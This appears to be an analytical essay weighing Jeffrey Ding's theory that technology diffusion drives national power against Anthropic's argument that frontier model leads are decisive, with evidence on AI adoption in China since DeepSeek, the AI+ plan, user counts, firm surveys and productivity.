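Ding states the limits of his argument near the beginning of both his 2023 testimonies to Congress and its advisers. The argument is about whether a rising power can exploit new technology and keep growing faster than its rivals. He says it has "less bearing" on prestige, control of global supply chains and military power, and he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that measures of innovation might rightly take priority in those areas.

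His policy conclusions go further. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, he wrote that much of Washington's effort to curb China's technological rise rested on a mistaken assessment, and that a slowing China was a more pressing worry than one overtaking the United States. But officials such as Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended export controls as a way to protect the military balance, and a theory of economic growth can't show that they were wrong.

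Ding bases his view of AI's military effects on separate work with Allan Dafoe on how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect militaries broadly and after long delays. Ding expects AI to take decades to have its largest military effects, through uses such as logistics and intelligence. This extension is reasonable, but it rests mainly on one historical technology.

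### The reviews of Ding's book

Ding developed the growth argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rose during three industrial revolutions because of their "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that gave large numbers of ordinary engineers the knowledge to apply a new technology. Britain had this for machinery, and the United States had it for machine tools and later for computers. This differs from the usual theory, in which a country rises by dominating the new, fast-growing industries of its time.

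In October 2025 the journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of Ding's book, with his reply, as *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). All the reviewers thought the book important, and most found its history persuasive.

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objected that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He added that if the effects take decades, the balance of power begins to shift long before any politician has a reason to act. He also found the book "devoid of politics", with nothing on who loses when a technology spreads.

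Ding replied that researchers can partly identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He cited the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, as an example of long-term investment. He also argued that leaders can learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He mostly agreed about the politics, and suggested that policies to spread technology are hard to pass because their benefits go to many scattered groups. He said that putting his findings to use was the politicians' job.

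Drezner's point about timing also makes Ding's argument harder to check. If AI takes decades to raise productivity, growth figures won't settle the question about China for a long time, and until then researchers have to rely on early adoption figures.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, wanted Ding to say beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, instead of inferring them from the countries where the technology spread. Ding conceded that he doesn't specify this. He wrote that the institutions have changed in form, from night lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, but still have the function of broadening engineering knowledge. His reply doesn't remove the risk of circular reasoning, because one can recognise that function only by its results. The book's statistical chapter, which tests the link between software engineering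 education and computer use across many countries, is a better answer.

David Kang of the University of Southern California gave two other reasons why Japan had failed to catch up. It had too few people and, more importantly in his view, it had grown complacent and put off economic reforms. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's income per head to have as large an economy. Ding didn't address complacency. He replied to the population argument that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan had come closer to catching up with America than China has. At its peak, he wrote, Japan's income per head was about 85% of America's and its GDP was 71%, while China's GDP is now around 65%.

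Those two Japanese figures can't be on the same basis. Ding estimates that Japan had about half of America's population, so 85% of America's income per head would make Japan's economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for prices. Ding is right that China is much further behind in income per head than Japan was, but his comparison of total size depends on the exchange rate.

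Kang also pointed out, using a figure from Ding's book, that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Ding replied only that China's level of productivity is still far below America's. That doesn't fully answer the point, because three decades of rapid improvement would be surprising in a country that was bad at adopting technology. The figure makes a deep-rooted diffusion deficit less likely, but it doesn't rule one out today, because some of the improvement came from market reforms and from people leaving farms for factories, and the period ended long ago.

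Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, asked who decides what counts as successful adoption, since systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy and "prone to overstatement" in practice. Ding answered him and Drezner together by citing the patent method, which helps identify a technology but doesn't show whether anyone is using it well. He had admitted to Costigan that good measures of diffusion are much harder to find than measures of innovation.

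### Whether the best models are decisive

Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could drive its own spread. Ding's reply to the reviews didn't address this question, but it is central to his dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) divides the contest between the two countries into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It calls intelligence the most important, partly because better models are easier to sell and more worth adopting. It gives three other reasons. Some capabilities take effect almost at once, and a military could field them in "weeks, not years". Advanced models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI will bring a lead in those fields too. And a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find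 better algorithms, while its models increasingly help to build their successors. The paper therefore expects a lead to grow by itself, and considers a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 an enormous advantage.

Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to fix more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure, which would not have required factories to reorganize around the technology.

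In his answer in ChinAI, Ding said that he had found slow diffusion in more than ten general-purpose technologies while researching his book. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons. Anthropic had supported its claim of "weeks" by discussing how fast engineers develop weapons in Ukraine, where Ding thinks the role of AI in drones has been oversold. He also complained that AI that surpasses humans is always two years away, and asked why Anthropic's date had moved from 2026 to 2028. This complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei had written 2026 or 2027 in his 2025 essay, which is consistent with arrival by 2028.

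Ding conceded that AI could be different if it begins to improve itself. But he pointed to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to change how they worked. For a time they spent Fridays cleaning up the AI's poor output, and their main job became designing the conditions it worked in and the feedback it received. If three specialists had to reorganise this much, Ding argued, a whole economy or army will need a long time to do the same.

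The same experiment could support Anthropic. Three people produced a complete product by a new method and adjusted to it as they went, which is very fast compared with electrification. A reader fairly commented under Ding's article that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. People had to work out how to use earlier general-purpose technologies, but a capable enough AI system could do part of that work itself. Ding's history, though good evidence about those earlier technologies, is weaker evidence about such a system.

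Ding's answer on cyberattacks hardly depends on diffusion. He granted "some validity" to the worry that Beijing would get early access to a model like Mythos, because Chinese rules may require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. But he thought the rules were ambiguous and wasn't convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders. By his own account, the growth argument applies less to military questions like this one.

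The two sides are closer on adoption than the tone of Ding's article suggests. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, and in its bad scenario for 2028, China does so. Ding says his research "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China adopts faster. He cites cloud adoption at half the American rate and expects a forthcoming paper to show that China also trails the United States in sharing technology between companies and the military. Anthropic offers little evidence of fast Chinese adoption beyond Beijing's AI+ Initiative, a government drive to spread AI through the economy. But "debunks" is also too strong, because Ding's main index test uses rankings from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

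## How far AI has spread through China's economy since DeepSeek

Most of the figures Ding used to show that China adopts technology slowly predate the AI systems now in dispute. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and when Ding testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee ten months later, none of his adoption or skills data was more recent than 2021.

| Measure | Date | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
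| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms' average rate of cloud adoption | 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| AI papers by university and company researchers together | 2015–2019 | less than half the US number | most in the world |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

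Ding also named industrial robots among the tools that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. This claim has held up poorly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. China has many times more factory workers than the United States, so these figures don't show that it uses more robots per worker, but they do suggest that its businesses aren't generally reluctant to buy robots.

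The university figure may have changed too. A university needs only one researcher with one paper to count, so the figure measures how widely basic expertise has spread. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding wrote that the education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018 and that universities across the country soon offered it. The first students to take a four-year degree would have graduated in 2022, just after his data end. More graduates don't guarantee more published researchers, though. Ding also cited a white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University, which found that many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

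The cloud figure matters most for AI because renting a model over the internet is the easiest way for a company to use one. Ding attributed the gap to problems that a few years of growth would not necessarily fix. Internet censorship and rules that keep data inside China make it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services or reach material stored abroad. Large state-owned companies worry about data security and hesitate to entrust their data to anyone else.

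### The rush to install DeepSeek

Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Chinese institutions began announcing that they had installed DeepSeek. The *Financial Times* described a nationwide push that included hospitals and local governments, and other reports listed the military among the early users. Lea Thome, in the journal *China Brief*, cited a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March.

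Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and more than 300 at the level below. If the think tank counted only those two levels, about a fifth of them had deployed DeepSeek within seven weeks. Few governments can reorganise their work that fast, so "fully deployed" probably meant only that officials had access to it.

In the summer of 2025, Ding quoted these reports in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* and complained that nobody had asked how a local government or a state-owned company actually runs DeepSeek. He answered with his translation of an article by Erica Zhao of Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. These customers mostly buy an all-in-one machine, a server with the model already installed. The biggest sellers included H3C and a subsidiary of Inspur, established hardware companies that had good relationships with state firms and banks. Zhao concluded that these relationships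 mattered more than the technology in winning orders.

Ding explained the preference for hardware partly by Chinese buyers' reluctance to pay for software, which he traced to widespread piracy in the 2000s. A year earlier, he had described state companies' unease about the cloud, which would also push them toward hardware.

The boom was short. In March, sellers complained that few enquiries turned into orders. From April, enquiries also fell, from hundreds a day to a little over ten. Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat orders and found one leading vendor that had received any, from a research institute that bought two more machines.

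Zhao's sources described several obstacles. Vendors often announced that a machine and an application were compatible before doing the work to make them so, which can take months of testing, on-site repairs and client training. Hospital managers watched salespeople's demonstrations and asked no questions. In a large hospital, the machine might not support enough users at once, while a small hospital's computer systems might be too outdated to connect to it.

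According to Ding, many state-owned companies and local governments bought a machine so they could say they had adopted DeepSeek. They gave little thought to the software, or to whether the full model would give a better return than a smaller, distilled one. Huang Zhong, an executive who had worked on these machines for two years, said many industries needed a large model combined with several small ones for particular tasks. The machines Zhao found in real use depended on industry-specific models and the customer's own data.

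This evidence deserves some weight, because the people complaining were selling the machines and had good reason to talk the market up. But it can't fully support Ding's title, which refers to "China's DeepSeek adoption" as a whole. An organisation that bought a server in March is unlikely to need another by July, so the lack of repeat orders proves little. The collapse in enquiries is better evidence, but only about demand for servers. It doesn't cover a factory that rents a model through the cloud or a clerk who uses DeepSeek's free app.

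The article also doesn't compare China with the United States. Ding had conceded in 2024 that the gap between building AI and using it "is not unique to China", citing a Reuters Institute survey from that spring in which only 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day. American companies have also bought AI they hardly used. Zhao's reporting makes it likely that the first wave of Chinese adoption was shallow, but China has a diffusion deficit in Ding's sense only if it is worse than its rivals at putting AI to use.

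Early in 2026, Ding returned to the subject in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, which translated Leiphone's summary of 2025. Leiphone wrote that all-in-one machines had become "things of the past" after four months. The summary confirms that the boom ended, but it drew on Leiphone's earlier articles, so it is not independent evidence of why.

### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its plan for the AI+ (or AI Plus) Initiative, which set targets for AI use. According to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, the government wants more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The legislature wrote the initiative into the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026.

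In 2024 Ding wrote that Beijing shared the preoccupation with invention he criticised in Washington, citing China's 2017 AI plan. The emphasis has since shifted notably. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) reports that the recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan define AI as a general-purpose technology and call for its use in every sector, which means Chinese policy now rests on much the same theory as Ding's book.

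It is less clear whether the plan will work. The targets count devices and agents together, so the figure could rise a long way just from people replacing their phones with ones that have AI built in. Officials installed systems for show during the DeepSeek rush, when adoption was fashionable, and a numerical target gives them another reason to do so. Kong and Li, who think China's AI is taking off, point to a national computing network, domestic chip design and data centres, which make adoption easier but don't show that it has happened.

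On 23 October 2026 the State Council, worried about jobs, told local governments to "exercise prudence" over the extent and pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, wrote that it was new for a body of that authority to ask so plainly for a slowdown, though he judged that policy still strongly favoured spreading AI. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) had reported in August that AI was beginning to reshape the job market. The guidelines are weak evidence that adoption has become real in some industries, since officials seldom try to slow something that isn't happening, but they could equally be a response to economists' forecasts.

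Ding's theory treats wide adoption of a technology as a source of national strength, but some Chinese economists fear that AI will worsen the economy's existing imbalances. If they are right, faster diffusion could bring China less growth than the theory predicts, at least for a while.

### People who have used AI

The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use, reported that 602 million people in China had used generative AI by December 2025. China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter that covered the figure, put annual growth at 141.7%. That implies about 249 million users a year earlier and an increase of about 350 million in 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1.

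The newsletter still put the United States ahead, with 54.6% of people using generative AI compared with 42.8% in China. These percentages probably cover different age groups. The Chinese figure is 602 million users out of a total population of about 1.4 billion, which includes small children and the very old. The American figure matches the result of an August 2025 survey of adults aged 18 to 64. If it came from that survey, the real gap is smaller than 12 points.

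That gap is remarkably small given Ding's argument. The 2017 index put China far behind the United States, but within about three years of ChatGPT's release China was close to it, despite being much poorer. However, Ding had always treated mobile payments as an exception, and a chatbot on a phone spreads in a similar way. The count also doesn't distinguish someone who asked one question from someone who uses AI all day at work. Ding had made the same distinction about the Reuters Institute survey, where many of the respondents had tried the tools only once or twice.

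### Companies that report using it

AI use in Chinese industry appears to have grown quickly, which counts against Ding's case. The research company IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using AI rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has cited the result.

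A fivefold rise in one year is too fast to represent factories that have reorganised around AI. The figure is more plausibly a count of firms where somebody has begun to use a language model for something. An agency responsible for promoting adoption also has an interest in repeating the number. Taken at face value, the rise would be among the fastest adoptions of any industrial technology and would directly contradict Ding, who in 2024 was citing a 2020 report in which fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based prediction to improve their business.

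There is no good American figure to compare with IDC's. The US Census Bureau's regular survey produces much lower percentages, but it covers businesses of every size and industry, many with only a few employees, and asks about the previous two weeks. A comparison would mostly reflect these differences in who was asked and how. There is therefore little support for either the claim that Chinese companies have overtaken American ones or Ding's claim to have debunked it.

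Sources also disagree about which companies are adopting AI. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that, based on his preliminary research, language models were still not cost-effective for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses. In *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones*, Wong (2026) reports that technology executives at a forum in Bali in July 2026 said nearly the opposite. They also credited China's agile markets, steady power supply and data exchanges. This is testimony from people promoting their industry, not survey data. But it fits what happened to the all-in-one machines, whose buyers were mostly large institutions that had slow procedures and wanted to show they were using AI.

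Price may explain part of the change. China Innovation Watch estimated that DeepSeek's V3.2 was about 25 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the scale a business would need. Cheap open-weight models remove much of the obstacle Ding described in 2023. They help less with the obstacles Zhao's sources described in 2025, because a free model doesn't fix a hospital's outdated records systems.

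Cloud prices offer a hint about demand that doesn't depend on survey answers. After a long price war, Alibaba and Baidu raised their AI computing prices by 34% in March 2026, and Tencent announced a 5% rise in April. Companies can seldom raise prices when customers are losing interest, so some of the demand that disappeared from all-in-one machines may have moved to the cloud. Export controls could also have contributed to the increases, since a chip shortage raises prices even if demand is flat.

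China AI Dispatch explained the price rises by citing usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models. In the week to 5 April 2026, OpenRouter's customers ran 12.96 trillion tokens (pieces of text) through Chinese models. Center for China Analysis' *China 5* gave the American total as 3.03 trillion and called the Chinese share nearly half of "the world's AI traffic". It was nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic, which leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or buys from a model's developer. Developers anywhere can use OpenRouter, so its totals measure how popular Chinese models are with its customers and provide almost no evidence about adoption inside China.

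Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open-weight models, urged policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy AI. Neither side in this dispute has much of that understanding. Huang (2026), in *The West is debating AI’s future with half the world absent*, a newspaper column written with Frederik Anseel, asserted that China's experiment with AI was running "at greater speed and scale" than the West's. The claim about scale is easy to accept because China has 602 million users. The claim about speed is harder to judge because, although the number of users multiplied in a year, hardly anyone has measured changes in how organisations work.

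### Productivity

Ding's theory is ultimately about economic growth, so the best test would be whether AI has made Chinese companies more productive. Neither side cites a figure that measures this. The numbers of users and adopters don't show whether AI has cut companies' costs.

The older productivity figures help Ding answer David Kang's point that productivity produced most of China's growth up to 2007, because they show that productivity growth had faded by the time Ding wrote. In his 2024 essay, Ding reported that it fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. By another estimate, productivity shrank by 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2017.

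The slowdown has other possible causes besides poor diffusion. Ding mentioned wasteful infrastructure spending and noted that productivity growth slowed in most other countries too, partly because the gains from computers and the internet were running out. The slowdown also happened before anyone could have used a large language model.

### How Ding's view has changed

Ding changed his mind about Chinese invention before DeepSeek became famous. By September 2024, a little over a year after "years, not months", he was writing that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks, and that China had become more competitive in "pioneering novel advances". But he argued that the gap in putting AI to use remained, so his case now rested almost entirely on diffusion.

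In March 2025, at the height of the rush to install DeepSeek, Kaiser Kuo invited Ding onto his *Sinica* podcast. In the episode, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, they discussed whether China's powerful technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source might be closing its diffusion deficit, and how Ding might alter the chapter on China in a second edition of his book. Ding stood by the book's thesis, saying that leadership depends less on creating brilliant Silicon Valleys than on the channels between them and places like Iowa City, where he grew up (Kuo 2025).

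Open source is a hard case for this thesis because it is itself a channel for spreading AI. Anyone in a smaller Chinese city can download a model that a Hangzhou laboratory has just finished. But they may lack an engineer who can make it work with the local hospital's records, and Ding's book says that training large numbers of such engineers decides the outcome. On this view, open weights make the shortage of skills matter more. Ding cited a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country was short of five million people with AI skills.

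China Innovation Watch also reported that 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025 went to robotics. One reason to treat this figure with caution is that a mid-April 2026 issue of Ding's newsletter included industry gossip about "overhyped embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Investors were betting on future use in factories, and in his reply to Anthropic in May, Ding still expected such use to come slowly.
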